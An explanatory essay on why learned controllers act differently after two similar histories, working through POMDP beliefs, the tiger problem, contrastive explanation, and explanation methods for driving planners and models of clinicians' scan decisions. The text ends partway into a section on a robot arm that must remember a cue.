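# Why a learned controller acts differently after two similar histories

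## The question, and what is needed to answer it

A learned controller is a program that chooses actions using a rule it acquired in training, rather than one an engineer wrote. This rule is called a policy. Learned controllers drive cars, walk robots over rough ground and play video games, and those built on language models carry out tasks on a computer. Engineers train them mainly in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the controller acts by trial and error, and a numerical reward shifts its policy towards actions that led to higher reward. In imitation learning, training adjusts the policy until its actions match those of a demonstrator, usually a person.

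At each step, the controller receives an observation, such as a camera image, a set of joint angles, or the text of a web page. The observations and actions so far make up the observation history. Some facts relevant to the next action don't appear in any single observation, such as how heavy the object in the gripper is, what lies under a cover, or which of two identical corridors the robot is in. These facts are hidden variables, and the controller can infer them only from its history.

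A controller may act differently after two histories that look almost the same to a person watching. Often the difference is sensible, because an earlier observation that the person overlooked changed the probabilities of a hidden variable's values. Sometimes the controller has learned a bad habit or chosen its action at random. Behaviour alone is rarely enough to tell which explanation is right. It helps to start with a problem small enough to solve on paper, where anyone can work out the right action after every history and check what made the difference.

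### Acting on a belief

The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is the standard model of acting when the state of the world is only partly observable. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra's *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (1998) brought methods for solving POMDPs from operations research into artificial intelligence. Its motivating example is a robot in an office building whose sensors sometimes mistake a T-junction for an L-junction. The robot may have strong evidence that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, but no way yet of telling which floor it is on.

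A POMDP has six parts. The first two are a set of states of the world and a set of actions. A transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a) gives the payoff. The last two parts are a set of possible observations and an observation function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of observing o after action a has led to s′. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The controller receives observations instead of the state itself.

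A policy that went straight from the latest observation to an action would do the same thing in every corridor that looks alike. Kaelbling and colleagues get round this by splitting the controller in two. A state estimator maintains a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states given the history, and a policy maps the belief to an action. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one:

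b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum over all the old states s gives the probability of each new state after the action, based on the old belief. The factor O then weights each new state by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

The belief is a sufficient statistic for the history, meaning that a correctly computed belief contains all the information that past observations and actions provide about the present state.

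A controller's history should include its actions as well as its observations, as a small example from Kaelbling and colleagues shows. Four squares stand in a row. The third from the left holds a goal, and the other three look identical. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes in the opposite direction, and a move into a wall leaves the controller where it was. The controller starts with equal chances of being on each of the three blank squares. If it moves east and does not see the goal, the probabilities for squares one, two and four become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. If its first move had been west instead, they would have been 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 after that move. The controller sees a blank square every time, so the difference between moving east first and moving west first comes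 only from its action.

### The tiger problem

The best-known example in the same paper has only two states. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a reward is behind the other. The controller can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. Opening the door with the reward scores 10, and opening the tiger's door scores −100. Listening scores −1 and returns the observation "left" or "right", which is the tiger's true side with probability 0.85. After any door opens, the problem resets and puts the tiger behind a door at random.

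With two states the belief is a single number b, the probability that the tiger is on the left. It starts at 0.50. Listening does not move the tiger, so the update only has to weigh the sound. After one "left":

b = (0.50 × 0.85) / (0.50 × 0.85 + 0.50 × 0.15) = 0.85

A second "left" raises the belief that the tiger is on the left to (0.85 × 0.85) / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15), which is 0.7225 / 0.745, or about 0.97. If the first sound was "right" instead, the belief after it is 0.15, and a "left" then raises it to (0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.85 × 0.15) = 0.50. The histories (left, left) and (right, left) end in the same observation, but the first makes the tiger's position nearly certain while the second leaves both positions equally likely.

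Each "left" multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by 0.85/0.15, about 5.7, and each "right" divides them by the same amount. The final odds therefore depend only on the number of lefts minus the number of rights, not on their order or total.

Now suppose that the controller has one action left. Opening the right door pays 10 if the tiger is on the left and costs 100 if it is not, so on average it is worth

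10b − 100(1 − b) = 110b − 100

Listening is worth −1, so opening the right door is better than listening when 110b − 100 > −1, that is, when b > 0.90. By symmetry, opening the left door is better when b < 0.10. In between, the controller should listen.

| Sounds so far | Lefts minus rights | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Average payoff of opening the right door | Best last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
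| right, left | 0 | 0.50 | −45 | listen |
| left | 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | listen |
| left, right, left | 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | listen |
| left, left, right | 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | listen |
| left, left | 2 | 0.97 | +6.7 | open the right door |

The threshold of 0.90 applies only to the last step. Kaelbling and colleagues found that with two steps left, the best plan never opens a door immediately, however lopsided the belief. Opening resets the problem, and the controller would then have nothing better to do with its final step than listen. For (left, left), opening immediately and then listening is worth about 5.7, while listening once more and then choosing is worth about 6.6. So the same history, with the same belief, leads to listening with two steps left and to opening with one. Anyone comparing two runs should check whether they had the same number of steps left before looking for a subtler cause.

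When there is no fixed end and later rewards count somewhat less than earlier ones, the optimal policy from even odds is to listen until one side has been heard two more times than the other, then open the opposite door. This policy chooses the same actions as the one-step rule after (left, left) and (right, left).

This long-run policy also shows that a controller can act on its history without computing a probability. Kaelbling and colleagues redraw the policy as a plan graph, which has a few nodes, each with an action and an arrow for every possible observation. The controller keeps a pointer to its current node, performs the action there and follows the arrow for the observation it receives. The pointer is its memory state, the term for whatever a controller carries from one step to the next. In a recurrent neural network, the memory state is a list of numbers, called the hidden state,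 which the network recomputes at every step. A memory state can be far smaller than the history because it only has to distinguish histories that call for different actions now or later.

How much memory this takes depends on the sensors. When the reliability of listening falls from 0.85 to 0.65, the optimal long-run policy waits until one side has been heard five more times than the other, which requires a larger graph. Hearing left twice now raises the belief in left only to about 0.78, so the controller takes the same action, listening again, after (left, left) and (right, left).

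### What "similar" can mean

Calling two histories similar can mean that they differ in few observations, that they end in the same observation, or that they imply nearly the same belief. People tend to use one of the first two meanings, because a log or a video shows observations.

In the tiger problem, the three do not always coincide. The histories (left, left) and (right, left) differ in only one sound and end in the same sound, but they give beliefs of 0.97 and 0.50. The histories (left) and (left, right, left) look quite different, since the second is three times as long and contains a contrary sound, yet both give exactly 0.85. So does (left, left, right), though it ends in the opposite sound.

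For a controller that acts optimally on what it can know, two histories are similar in the relevant sense when they produce close beliefs. Its action, however, depends on which side of a threshold the belief falls. Beliefs as far apart as 0.50 and 0.85 both lead to listening, but beliefs of 0.89 and 0.91 lead to different actions at the last step.

We can't assume any of this about a trained network. Training may have given it something close to a belief or something cruder, and finding out which is a large part of explaining what it did.

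### Two kinds of "why"

"Why did it open the door?" is an incomplete question. In a review of more than 250 papers in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, the computer scientist Tim Miller found that people explain events by contrast. They want to know why this happened and not that, even when they leave the second half unspoken. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber distinguished four forms of explanatory question, and each has a version for the tiger:

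- The plain question asks why an object has a property. Why did the controller open the right door?
- A P-contrast asks why the object has that property rather than another. Why did it open the door rather than listen?
- An O-contrast compares two objects. Why did this copy of the controller open the door, while that copy listened?
- A T-contrast compares one object at two times. Why did the controller open the door this time but listen last time?

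A good answer to any of the contrastive forms is shorter than a full causal history. Under the philosopher Peter Lipton's Difference Condition, an explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a cause of P together with the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q. If a program labels a picture as a crow and someone asks why it didn't choose magpie, a good answer is that the bird lacks a magpie's white colouring. Its beak and feathers don't explain the choice, because a magpie has them too. In the tiger problem, the 100-point penalty, the 85% reliability and the second sound all help cause the controller to open a door after (left, left), but they are the same after (right, left), so none of them explains the difference.

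Lipton also saw that the two halves of a contrast need not exclude each other. We can ask why one leaf is blue while another is yellow, though both could have been blue. The philosopher Ylikoski considered this a different type of question, in which a real second event stands in for an imagined alternative. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* similarly argues that contrasts between two independent events, such as what happened to Smith and what happened to Jones, do not have the structure of a fact and a rejected alternative.

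Miller (2018) formalized the distinction. An "alternative" question has the form "why P rather than Q?", where Q, the foil, is a hypothetical event. A "congruent" question has the form "why P here but Q there?", where both events happened, in different situations. The published version, *Contrastive explanation* (Miller, 2021), renames these questions "counterfactual" and "bi-factual". The older word "congruent" is handier because "counterfactual" already has several other meanings.

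Many methods exist for answering the alternative question. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) surveys methods that construct an input that is as close as possible to the real one but would have led the system to decide otherwise, which is the idea behind counterfactual states. Miller wrote in 2021 that he knew of no work in explainable AI on the congruent question of why a system did P this time but Q last time. He points to evidence of demand for such work in a study of intensive-care clinicians using an AI diagnosis tool, some of whom wanted to see past patients with similar complaints and vital signs whose diagnoses were not necessarily the same.

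The two questions can have different answers even when the action is the same. The first is why the controller opened after (left, left) instead of listening. Either sound answers it, because changing either one to "right" would have made the controller listen. The second is why the controller opened after (left, left) but listened after (right, left). Only the first sound answers this, because it is the only difference between the two real histories being compared.

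### Miller's conditions, applied to the tiger

Miller's account uses structural causal models, in which a fixed equation sets each variable's value from the values of other variables. A simple model for the tiger problem contains the first sound, the second sound, the belief computed from them, and the action computed from the belief. Miller's definition of cause comes from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Roughly, a set of values is an actual cause of an event if both occurred, the event would not have occurred if those values had been different (perhaps with some other variables held at their actual values), and the set contains nothing unnecessary. A partial cause is any part of such a set. For instance, after four lefts, changing one sound still leaves a lead of two and a belief of 0.97, so no single sound is a complete cause of the opening. Changing two sounds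 prevents the opening, so each of the two is a partial cause.

A congruent contrastive cause is a pair of settings of the same variables, call them X = x and X = y. When the same causal model governs both situations, the pair must meet four conditions:

1. X = x is a partial cause of the first event in the first situation.
2. X = y is a partial cause of the second event in the second situation.
3. The two settings have no value in common, which is Lipton's Difference Condition in formal dress.
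4. X is as large as it can be without breaking the other three conditions.

Let the first event be the opening after (left, left) and the second the listening after (right, left). The first sound meets the conditions. Changing it from "left" to "right" in the run that ended in opening would have led to listening, and changing it from "right" to "left" in the run that ended in listening would have led to opening. Its values also differ between the two runs. The second sound is a cause in both runs as well. After (right, left), for example, changing it would have produced (right, right), and the controller would have opened the left door. But the second sound was "left" in both runs, so it fails the third condition, that the values differ.

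The belief, which was 0.97 in one run and 0.50 in the other, is also a contrastive cause. It counts separately from the first sound because changing either alone is enough to change the action, and an actual cause may contain nothing superfluous. The question therefore has two correct answers, at different points along one causal chain. Which one is worth giving depends on what the questioner already knows. Under Miller's definition of contrastive *explanation*, a contrastive cause counts as an explanation only if it is new to the questioner. Someone with both logs open can already see that the first sound differed, so only the belief would be new to them.

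The tiger's location is not on the list. Suppose the tiger was behind the left door in both runs, and the first sound in the history (right, left) was an error. The hidden variable then had the same value throughout, and only the evidence about it differed, so the tiger's location cannot explain why the controller acted differently.

Miller then proves a theorem that makes the definition useful in practice. If the contrastive causes in the first situation take their values from the second, the second event occurs in the first situation, and the same holds in reverse. In the tiger example, swapping the first sounds turns each history into the other, so the actions swap too. Swapping the beliefs while leaving the sounds alone has the same effect, since the action depends on the sounds only through the belief.

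The exchange has to be complete, though. The controller opens the right door after (left, left) and the left door after (right, right), and both sounds are contrastive causes. Swapping only the first sound makes both histories mixed, and the controller then listens in each, which it did in neither original history. An experimenter who swaps one of several differences and sees neither original action has therefore not shown that the difference had no effect.

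Miller acknowledges that one cannot prove a definition of this sort correct, only show that it behaves as people expect. His definition of explanation sometimes does not, and has needed repair. McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, point out that it depends on Halpern and Pearl's original definition of explanation, which Halpern has since replaced because it gives odd results. Their example is a forest that burns if lightning strikes, or if someone drops a match where there is spilt benzine. If the observer already takes the lightning for granted, Miller's definition allows "nobody dropped a match" as an explanation of why there was a fire rather than none. McAreavey and Liu offer two variants built on sounder foundations, and a modular version that works with any definition of ordinary explanation. They also make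 explicit an assumption in Miller's proof, that fact and foil cannot both be true.

The faults that McAreavey and Liu find have a limited effect on the congruent question. Their paper treats only the "rather than" case, and the faults are in the definition of explanation, whereas the four conditions above define a *cause* and rest on Halpern's later, revised account of causation.

### Where a difference in action can come from

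The exchange test finds which differing value mattered, but not whether it should have. When a controller acts differently after two similar histories, the cause may be evidence about a hidden variable, an irrelevant feature of the history, chance in the choice of action, or a near-tie between actions.

The example above illustrates the role of evidence. The first sound changed the probability that the tiger was on the left, and therefore which action had the highest expected reward.

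On a given pair of histories, a controller that relies on an irrelevant feature can act exactly like one that tracks the belief. For example, a controller might learn to open a door whenever the last two sounds match, and otherwise to listen. It opens the right door after (left, left) and listens after (right, left), and swapping the first sounds swaps its actions. A controller that tracks the belief does the same, and Miller's conditions pick out the first sound for both. But the order of the sounds carries no information about the tiger, so the matching rule makes mistakes after longer histories. After (right, left, left) the belief is 0.85 and the best last action is to listen, which loses 1 point. The matching rule opens the door and loses 6.5 points on average. After (left, left, right, left) the belief is 0.97 and it should open the door, but it listens. Gajcin and Dusparic give reliance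 on spurious correlations of this general kind as a reason for developers to examine a system before they deploy it. The example suggests that examining one pair of histories would not be enough.

Many policies give each action a probability and then draw one at random. Kaelbling and colleagues note that a controller without memory does somewhat better if it randomises, since a fixed response to each observation tends to trap it in loops. But a random draw complicates every comparison. Suppose a policy opens the door with probability 0.7 after one history and 0.4 after another. The controller draws a number between 0 and 1, opens the door if the number is below that probability, and listens otherwise. In one run it draws 0.3 after the first history and opens the door. In another it draws 0.8 after the second history and listens. If the histories are swapped and the draws kept, neither action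 changes, since 0.3 is also below 0.4 and 0.8 is also above 0.7. If the draws are swapped instead, the actions swap too. The contrastive cause of this particular difference is therefore the draw, even though the histories differ in how often they lead to opening.

If the draws had been 0.5 and 0.6, we would have attributed the difference in action to the histories. An investigator seldom sees the draw, so the practical remedy is to resample, which means running the same controller on the same history many times and counting how often it takes each action.

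Philosophers disagree about what a probabilistic hypothesis can explain about a single pair of runs. Carl Hempel held that a hypothesis cannot explain an event to which it gives a probability below one half, while Wesley Salmon and Richard Jeffrey held that it can. Sober argues in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories* that contrastive questions further limit what probabilistic hypotheses can explain. For example, the hypothesis that the controller opens the door 70% of the time after a given history accounts well for a long record of runs, but it explains little about why the controller opened the door on Tuesday and listened on Wednesday.

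A near-tie between two actions can make a controller act differently after similar histories, even without randomness. If listening in the tiger problem were 75% reliable, hearing the tiger on the left twice would bring the belief that it is there to 0.5625/0.625 = 0.90, and opening the other door and listening would each be worth −1. A trained network would open the door if its internal estimate were slightly above that threshold and listen if it were slightly below. Rounding error or a trivial detail of the history could decide which it did. The exchange test might find the cause, but that cause would hardly affect how well the controller did. At a belief of 0.901, opening is better than listening by only about a tenth of a point, while the penalty for opening the wrong door is 100 points.

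## A self-driving planner and a model of clinicians, whose beliefs can be read

A planner is a controller that works out its actions from an explicit model of the world. Some planners for self-driving cars solve a POMDP, so they compute a belief at every step, and a developer can print it out. The belief alone doesn't explain why the car stopped. It may cover several hidden variables, such as whether a car is coming in each of two lanes and whether the traffic light has changed, and perhaps only one of these uncertainties made the car stop.

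In *Explaining the Behavior of POMDP-based Agents Through the Impact of Counterfactual Information*, Mahmud, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2024) proposed Sequential Information Probing (SIP), a way to find out which uncertainty affects a planner's behavior. SIP reveals chosen hidden variables to the planner and measures how its actions and expected reward change.

### Revealing what the planner could not see

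SIP uses two versions of the same POMDP: the original world, which is the problem as the planner normally faces it, and a mirror world, which is identical except that the planner observes the chosen variables perfectly. The planner spends some steps in the mirror world, then returns to the original. Comparing it with a planner that stayed in the original world throughout isolates the effect of the extra information.

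There are three ways of returning, and they differ in what the planner can count on:

- In the fixed-length version, the planner stays in the mirror world for exactly K steps and adapts its plan to this.
- In the random-length version, it returns after each step with a fixed probability. It adapts its plan, but it can never be sure of having the information at the next step.
- In the myopic version, it stays for K steps but keeps the policy computed for the original world. Each revealed fact sharpens its belief, but it doesn't plan on receiving more.

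The first measure is the Value of Information (VoI), the gain in expected reward from seeing a set of variables F for K steps:

VoI(b, F, K) = average over states s drawn from b of [V_F,s(b, K) − V(b)]

V(b) is the planner's expected total reward from belief b without help, and V_F,s(b, K) is its expected total reward with the information if the true state is s. Since the true state is unknown, the average weights each state by the planner's belief.

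The tiger problem gives a one-step example. With one action left, a controller given the tiger's location opens the other door and scores 10. Without that information, its best action at a belief of 0.50 is to listen, which scores −1, so the information is worth 11. After (left, left), the belief is 0.97 and opening the right door scores 6.7 on average, so the information is worth only about 3.3. The information is worth 11 at every belief between 0.10 and 0.90, because listening is the best action throughout that range. Outside it, the value falls linearly to zero as the belief approaches 0 or 1.

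The figure of 3.3 is an average over two cases. If the tiger is on the left, as the controller expects, the knowledge changes nothing. If it is on the right, the knowledge turns a loss of 100 into a gain of 10, but the controller gives this case a probability of only 0.03, and 0.03 × 110 is about 3.3. A confident mistake therefore produces a low VoI, so developers who use VoI to look for trouble will find cases where the planner is uncertain but miss those where it is confidently wrong.

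VoI measures what the planner stands to gain from information, regardless of what it then does. The second measure, the Influence of Information (IoI), applies to a particular run. For each action taken, divide the action's probability under the original policy by its probability when the planner can see the revealed variables, then take the base-2 logarithm. IoI is the sum of these logarithms over the run, averaged over the states the world may have been in. An IoI of one bit means the information makes the behaviour half as likely, and a negative IoI means it makes the behaviour more likely.

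A planner that always takes its best action gives every other action a probability of zero, which would make the logarithm infinite. Mahmud and colleagues avoid this by giving the other actions a small probability. If the tiger problem's two other actions share 1%, listening at a belief of 0.50 has a probability of 0.99 without the information and 0.005 with it, so the IoI is log₂(198), or 7.6 bits. For opening the right door after (left, left), the IoI is only 0.23 bits, since the information would have changed that action in 3% of cases. If the other actions share 0.1% instead, the IoI for listening rises to 11 bits. For a planner of this kind, the number of bits is useful for comparing actions but means little by itself.

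Mahmud and colleagues use IoI to separate actions that seek information from actions that pursue the goal, on the grounds that a planner has less reason to seek what it already knows. The last step of the tiger problem is an exception. Listening there has an IoI of 7.6 bits, but no later action can use the sound, and the controller listens only because opening either door is too risky. A high IoI shows that a lack of information shaped the action, but the action may have been a way to avoid risk rather than to gain information.

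When SIP reveals several variables together, it divides the effect among them using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint reward. The rule adds the variables one at a time in every possible order and averages each variable's contribution across those orders. Suppose that revealing one lane alone is worth 1 point, revealing another alone is worth 3, and revealing both is worth 8. The first lane contributes 1 if it is added first and 5 if it is added second, so its share is 3. The other contributes 3 or 7, so its share is 5, and the two shares add up to 8.

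### An intersection with two uncertain lanes

Mahmud and colleagues' main example is a car at an intersection, where other cars may approach in two lanes, L1 and L2. Going straight on is more efficient than turning right. If the car could see everything, it would wait for traffic in L2 to pass and move into the intersection, then go straight on if L1 was clear or turn right quickly if L1 was blocked.

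The car's sensors need time to estimate the traffic, and the estimates improve with each step it waits and get worse with each step it drives. So the car waits until it has a good estimate for L2, lets any traffic pass and turns right. It doesn't attempt the efficient route even when it starts out certain about both lanes, because moving would make it uncertain about L1 again, and waiting in the middle of the intersection for a better estimate is dangerous.

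Revealing both lanes for one step shortens the wait. The car still turns right, but it no longer spends time improving its estimates, and sometimes it turns at once. If both lanes are guaranteed to be revealed for several steps, the car sometimes goes straight instead. When the number of steps was random, it never went straight, even when it could expect more than six steps of information. It avoided the efficient route because it might not know about L1 one step later, and a method that corrects only the car's current belief would miss this.

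### Tests in simulation and on the road

The intersection was one of four simulated driving problems in the tests. The others were an unprotected left turn, an intersection where a traffic light governs the car and an oncoming vehicle, and an encounter with a pedestrian. Each was small, with 12 to 36 states. The car received a large penalty for collisions and near-collisions, and a higher reward for crossing promptly.

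VoI is available before the car acts, so it would be useful if it predicted which variables will influence the action. Mahmud and colleagues ranked the variables by VoI at the start of a run and by IoI over the whole run. In the fixed-length version, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.88 for the left turn, 0.78 for the traffic light, 0.53 for the pedestrian and 0.48 for the intersection. A high VoI is a reasonable first clue that a variable mattered, but it is a much better clue in some problems than in others.

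The choice of VoI version also affects the ranking. The rankings from the fixed-length and myopic versions had a rank correlation of 0.82 on the left turn but only 0.19 on the pedestrian problem (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Two developers analysing the same moment in the pedestrian problem could blame different variables only because they had assumed different things about how the planner would use the information.

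Repeating the whole calculation 30 times gave very consistent explanations for these small problems. For problems too large to solve this way, Mahmud and colleagues train a neural network to estimate the values with and without the revealed variables. The network's explanations varied more between training runs. With the training method they recommend, the network matched the original policy's actions 91% to 99% of the time, so it occasionally explains an action that the planner would not have taken.

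They also implemented VoI in a real autonomous vehicle. The vehicle's decision module chooses whether to go, stop, edge forward or turn, using separate POMDPs for pedestrians, other vehicles, traffic lights and so on. The developers' screen shows a question mark over each relevant object, and the mark becomes more solid as the VoI rises. The system computed ten explanations a second for each of about 20 POMDPs.

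On a test drive in a city with a safety driver, the car stopped at a red light. Its estimate of the light was accurate, and no question mark appeared. When the light turned green, the car stayed where it was for a while, and a bright question mark appeared over the light, with fainter ones over an oncoming vehicle. The car first stood still because it estimated with high confidence that the light was red, and then because its estimate that the light was green was still uncertain. A planner like this may wait at one green light and drive through another because the first changed more recently, even though the two would look the same in a photograph.

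This is a single episode, which Mahmud and colleagues picked because it was simple. They describe the display as a way for developers to explore possible reasons for what the car did, and they left user studies for later.

### Beliefs inferred from clinicians' records

*Explaining by Imitating* (Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues, 2023) describes INTERPOLE, a method that first appeared at a conference in 2021. A doctor's belief can't be read directly, so INTERPOLE infers it from medical records. It learns a policy that imitates the clinicians and is designed so that a person can read its belief.

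The records come from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative and cover 1,737 patients with visits six months apart. The hidden variable is the patient's condition, which is normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment (MCI) or dementia. At each visit the clinician sees a dementia rating and decides whether to order an MRI scan. The scan measures the volume of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory.

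INTERPOLE updates its belief by Bayes' rule, as the tiger's listener does, but it doesn't assume that the clinician knows how reliable the tests are or how the disease progresses. It estimates the probabilities that the clinician appears to be using, which may be wrong. To turn the belief into an action, it gives each action a a mean vector μ_a, which is a point in the same space as the belief b:

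π(a | b) = exp(−η‖b − μ_a‖²) / Σ exp(−η‖b − μ_a′‖²)

The sum runs over all actions a′. The most likely action is the one with the mean vector nearest to the belief. The boundary between two actions is the set of points equally far from both mean vectors, and η sets how sharply the choice changes there.

An example with invented numbers shows how similar patients can get different tests. Suppose beliefs list the probabilities of normal, MCI and dementia, in that order, and the mean vector is (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) for ordering a scan and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for not ordering one. If the belief about one patient is (0.55, 0.30, 0.15), its squared distance is 0.215 from the first vector and 0.105 from the second, so a scan is less likely than no scan. If the belief about another patient is (0.45, 0.40, 0.15), the two distances swap and a scan is more likely. With η = 20, the probability of a scan is 10%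 for the first patient and 90% for the second. With η = 1, the probabilities are 47% and 53%, so if the two patients got different tests, the difference would be mostly due to chance.

Two real patients illustrate both situations. The first was functioning normally. The clinicians' inferred belief about this patient stayed near the boundary at every visit after the first, and they ordered a scan at about half of the visits. The second patient appeared to be declining from MCI towards dementia, and clinicians ordered a scan at every visit. The model explains why the second patient got a scan on a day when the first did not, since only the belief about the first patient was near the boundary. It cannot explain why the first patient got a scan at one visit and not at the next, because the belief had hardly changed and the choice was nearly a tie, as in the tiger problem.

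A third patient had no scan at the first two visits, although the fitted policy strongly favoured one. A scan at the third visit then made impairment nearly certain, but an earlier scan might have done so 12 months sooner. Hüyük and colleagues found this pattern in 6.5% of patients. Here the belief does not explain the missing scans, and the model can only flag them as a departure from usual practice.

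The model can also estimate what a scan might have revealed. A fourth patient's scans barely changed the belief, but a different result would have moved it sharply towards MCI, so the scans were worth ordering. By this test, 19% of all scans may have been unnecessary, because no result would have changed the belief much. Unlike SIP's VoI, this test measures only how far the belief could move, not whether moving it would have benefited the patient, because the model contains no rewards.

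All these findings depend on how well the model fits. A common measure of fit is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen visit with a scan above one without, and guessing scores 0.5. INTERPOLE scored 0.60, and a recurrent network trained only to imitate scored 0.61. Making the policy readable therefore reduced accuracy very little, but neither model predicts scans well, and both leave out much of what determined whether a scan was ordered.

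Hüyük and colleagues then surveyed nine clinicians from four countries. They showed each clinician one patient's history in three forms: the latest entry alone, a full list of observations and actions, and a path of beliefs across a triangle whose corners are the three conditions. All nine preferred the path. Seven preferred decision boundaries to a reward function as a description of the policy.

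The comments were less favourable than the votes. One clinician pointed out that guidelines recommend MRI mainly to rule out other causes of impairment, such as ones that need surgery, and guessed that this was why the example patient had been scanned. INTERPOLE cannot represent that reason because none of its three conditions stands for another cause. Another clinician objected that the triangle joins normal functioning directly to dementia, although patients usually pass through MCI first. The survey asked which picture expressed a given hypothesis most readily, so the result is evidence that the picture is clear but not that the clinicians had reasoned that way.

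### Fewer scans after a diagnosis

*POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) raises a different objection. Once a patient has a firm diagnosis of dementia, further scans add little and clinicians stop ordering them. The paper argues that INTERPOLE's boundaries can produce few scans for healthy patients and many for patients with MCI, but not the drop after diagnosis, because that would require the same action in separate regions of belief.

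Two of their illustrative patients show the pattern. Both had a low hippocampal volume at their first visit.

| Visit | Patient B's dementia rating | Scan for B? | Patient C's dementia rating | Scan for C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | questionable | yes | severe | no |
| 2 | questionable | yes | severe | no |
| 3 | questionable | yes | severe | no |
| 4 | severe | no | severe | no |

The objection is too broad as a claim about geometry. The rule "scan if the probability of MCI is above 0.3" is a single straight boundary across the triangle, with the MCI corner on one side and the normal and dementia corners on the other. INTERPOLE could represent it with two mean vectors. The objection does apply to the boundary INTERPOLE learned from these records. It would also apply wherever clinicians hold the same belief about two patients but treat them differently, for example because one has already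 had a scan.

Pace and colleagues instead propose POETREE, a decision tree with a memory. At each branching point, it combines the new observations with a list of numbers that summarises the patient's history, and computes the probability of taking the right-hand branch. The leaf it reaches gives a probability for each action and a new list of numbers for the next visit. To make the tree readable, they absorb the history into the thresholds, so a clinician sees an ordinary flow chart about ratings and scans, which changes from visit to visit. Patient B's history, for instance, makes the next tree more cautious, and it may call for a scan after a change in the rating even if the last scan looked acceptable.

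The table doesn't require memory, since "no scan if the rating is severe" fits every row with a severe rating. The full set of records gives better evidence that history matters. On the ranking measure above, a tree without memory scored 0.53 and POETREE scored 0.62. Pace and colleagues' own run of INTERPOLE scored 0.44, which is worse than guessing and well below the 0.60 that Hüyük and colleagues had reported, so the comparison between POETREE and INTERPOLE is less secure. Their clearest result comes from simulated patients, whose doctor treats anyone who tested positive at any of the last three steps. On these patients, POETREE scored 0.99 and INTERPOLE scored 0.84.

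Five practising UK clinicians rated out of ten how well they could follow each model. The tree without memory got 9.3, POETREE 8.3, INTERPOLE 7.3 and a recurrent network 0.3. The clinicians found it unclear how INTERPOLE gets from a patient's observations to a point in the triangle. They also noted that POETREE's summary of the history remains hard to interpret, which matters here because that summary is all that can differ between two patients with the same current observations.

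### What these explanations assume

SIP needs a model of the world that specifies the possible states, how they change, the rewards, and how accurate the sensors are. Its neural-network version needs at least a simulator that can reveal the hidden variables. If the model leaves out something that affects the planner's real surroundings, such as a cyclist, SIP cannot show that the planner lacked information about it. In return, SIP works with the belief the planner actually uses.

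INTERPOLE doesn't need a true model of the disease, but Hüyük and colleagues note that the Alzheimer's records don't include clinicians' actual beliefs to compare with the ones it infers. They also say the method describes how clinicians effectively behave without identifying their real intentions.

The researchers could check the inferred beliefs only in simulation. In one simulation, a patient is equally likely to be healthy or ill, and the diagnostic test is wrong 40% of the time for both. The simulated doctor believes the test misses only 20% of ill patients, and tends to declare a patient healthy after two negative results. On the doctor's assumptions, each negative result multiplies the odds of health by 0.6/0.2 = 3, so two give odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% belief that the patient is healthy. With the true error rate, each negative result multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and two give a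 belief of about 69%. INTERPOLE correctly put the doctor's threshold at about 90%. A method that assumed the test's true error rate put it at about 70%, but reproduced much the same decisions.

The same behaviour can therefore fit two different beliefs. In this experiment, Hüyük and colleagues also gave INTERPOLE the doctor's starting belief, because they had found during training that the method could offset a change in that belief by changing the assumed reliability of the test. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) makes the strong general claim that behaviour reveals nothing useful about what produced it without some assumptions about the decision-maker. An investigator studying a trained network can at least look for the proposed belief in the network's memory, which isn't possible with a clinician's records.

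### Routes that a different belief would change

An explanation can also be worded in terms of a planner's beliefs. Stein (2021), in *Generating high-quality explanations for navigation in partially-revealed environments*, considers a robot in an unfamiliar university building, with an unseen goal about 100 metres to its left. The robot can follow a hallway or enter a classroom, which is probably a dead end. A neural network estimates a few quantities for each option from the robot's camera images, including the likelihood that the option leads to the goal, and the planner uses these estimates to choose a route. If the robot enters the classroom, the explanation gives the changes in the estimates that would have made it follow the hallway instead. For example, the explanation might be that the robot would have followed the hallway if the network had estimated a lower likelihood that the classroom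 leads to the goal.

Because the planner acts on these estimates, a developer can make the stated change and see whether the route changes. This tests whether the quantity named in the explanation controls the action, which the clinicians' preferences could not test. Stein also makes generating explanations part of the network's training. In simulated buildings based on real floor plans, the resulting planner's average cost was 9.1% lower than that of a planner without learning. After developers used the explanations to correct bad behaviour, the reduction grew to 12.7%.

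## A robot arm that must remember a cue

A developer can print out a driving planner's belief, but most trained networks have only a memory state, whose numbers have no specified meaning. It helps to know what those numbers must contain before searching them for the cause of an action. In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation Under Partial Observability*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) worked out the minimum a controller must remember to imitate a given expert. They then trained networks on simulated robot tasks and measured how close the networks' memories came to that minimum.

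### Two cues and two waits

In the main task, a robot arm sees two cues at the start. One shows which side to grasp an object from, and the other shows which slot to put it in. The cues disappear, and the arm waits, grasps the object, waits again and places it. The expert is a scripted program that waits the same way whatever the cues were.

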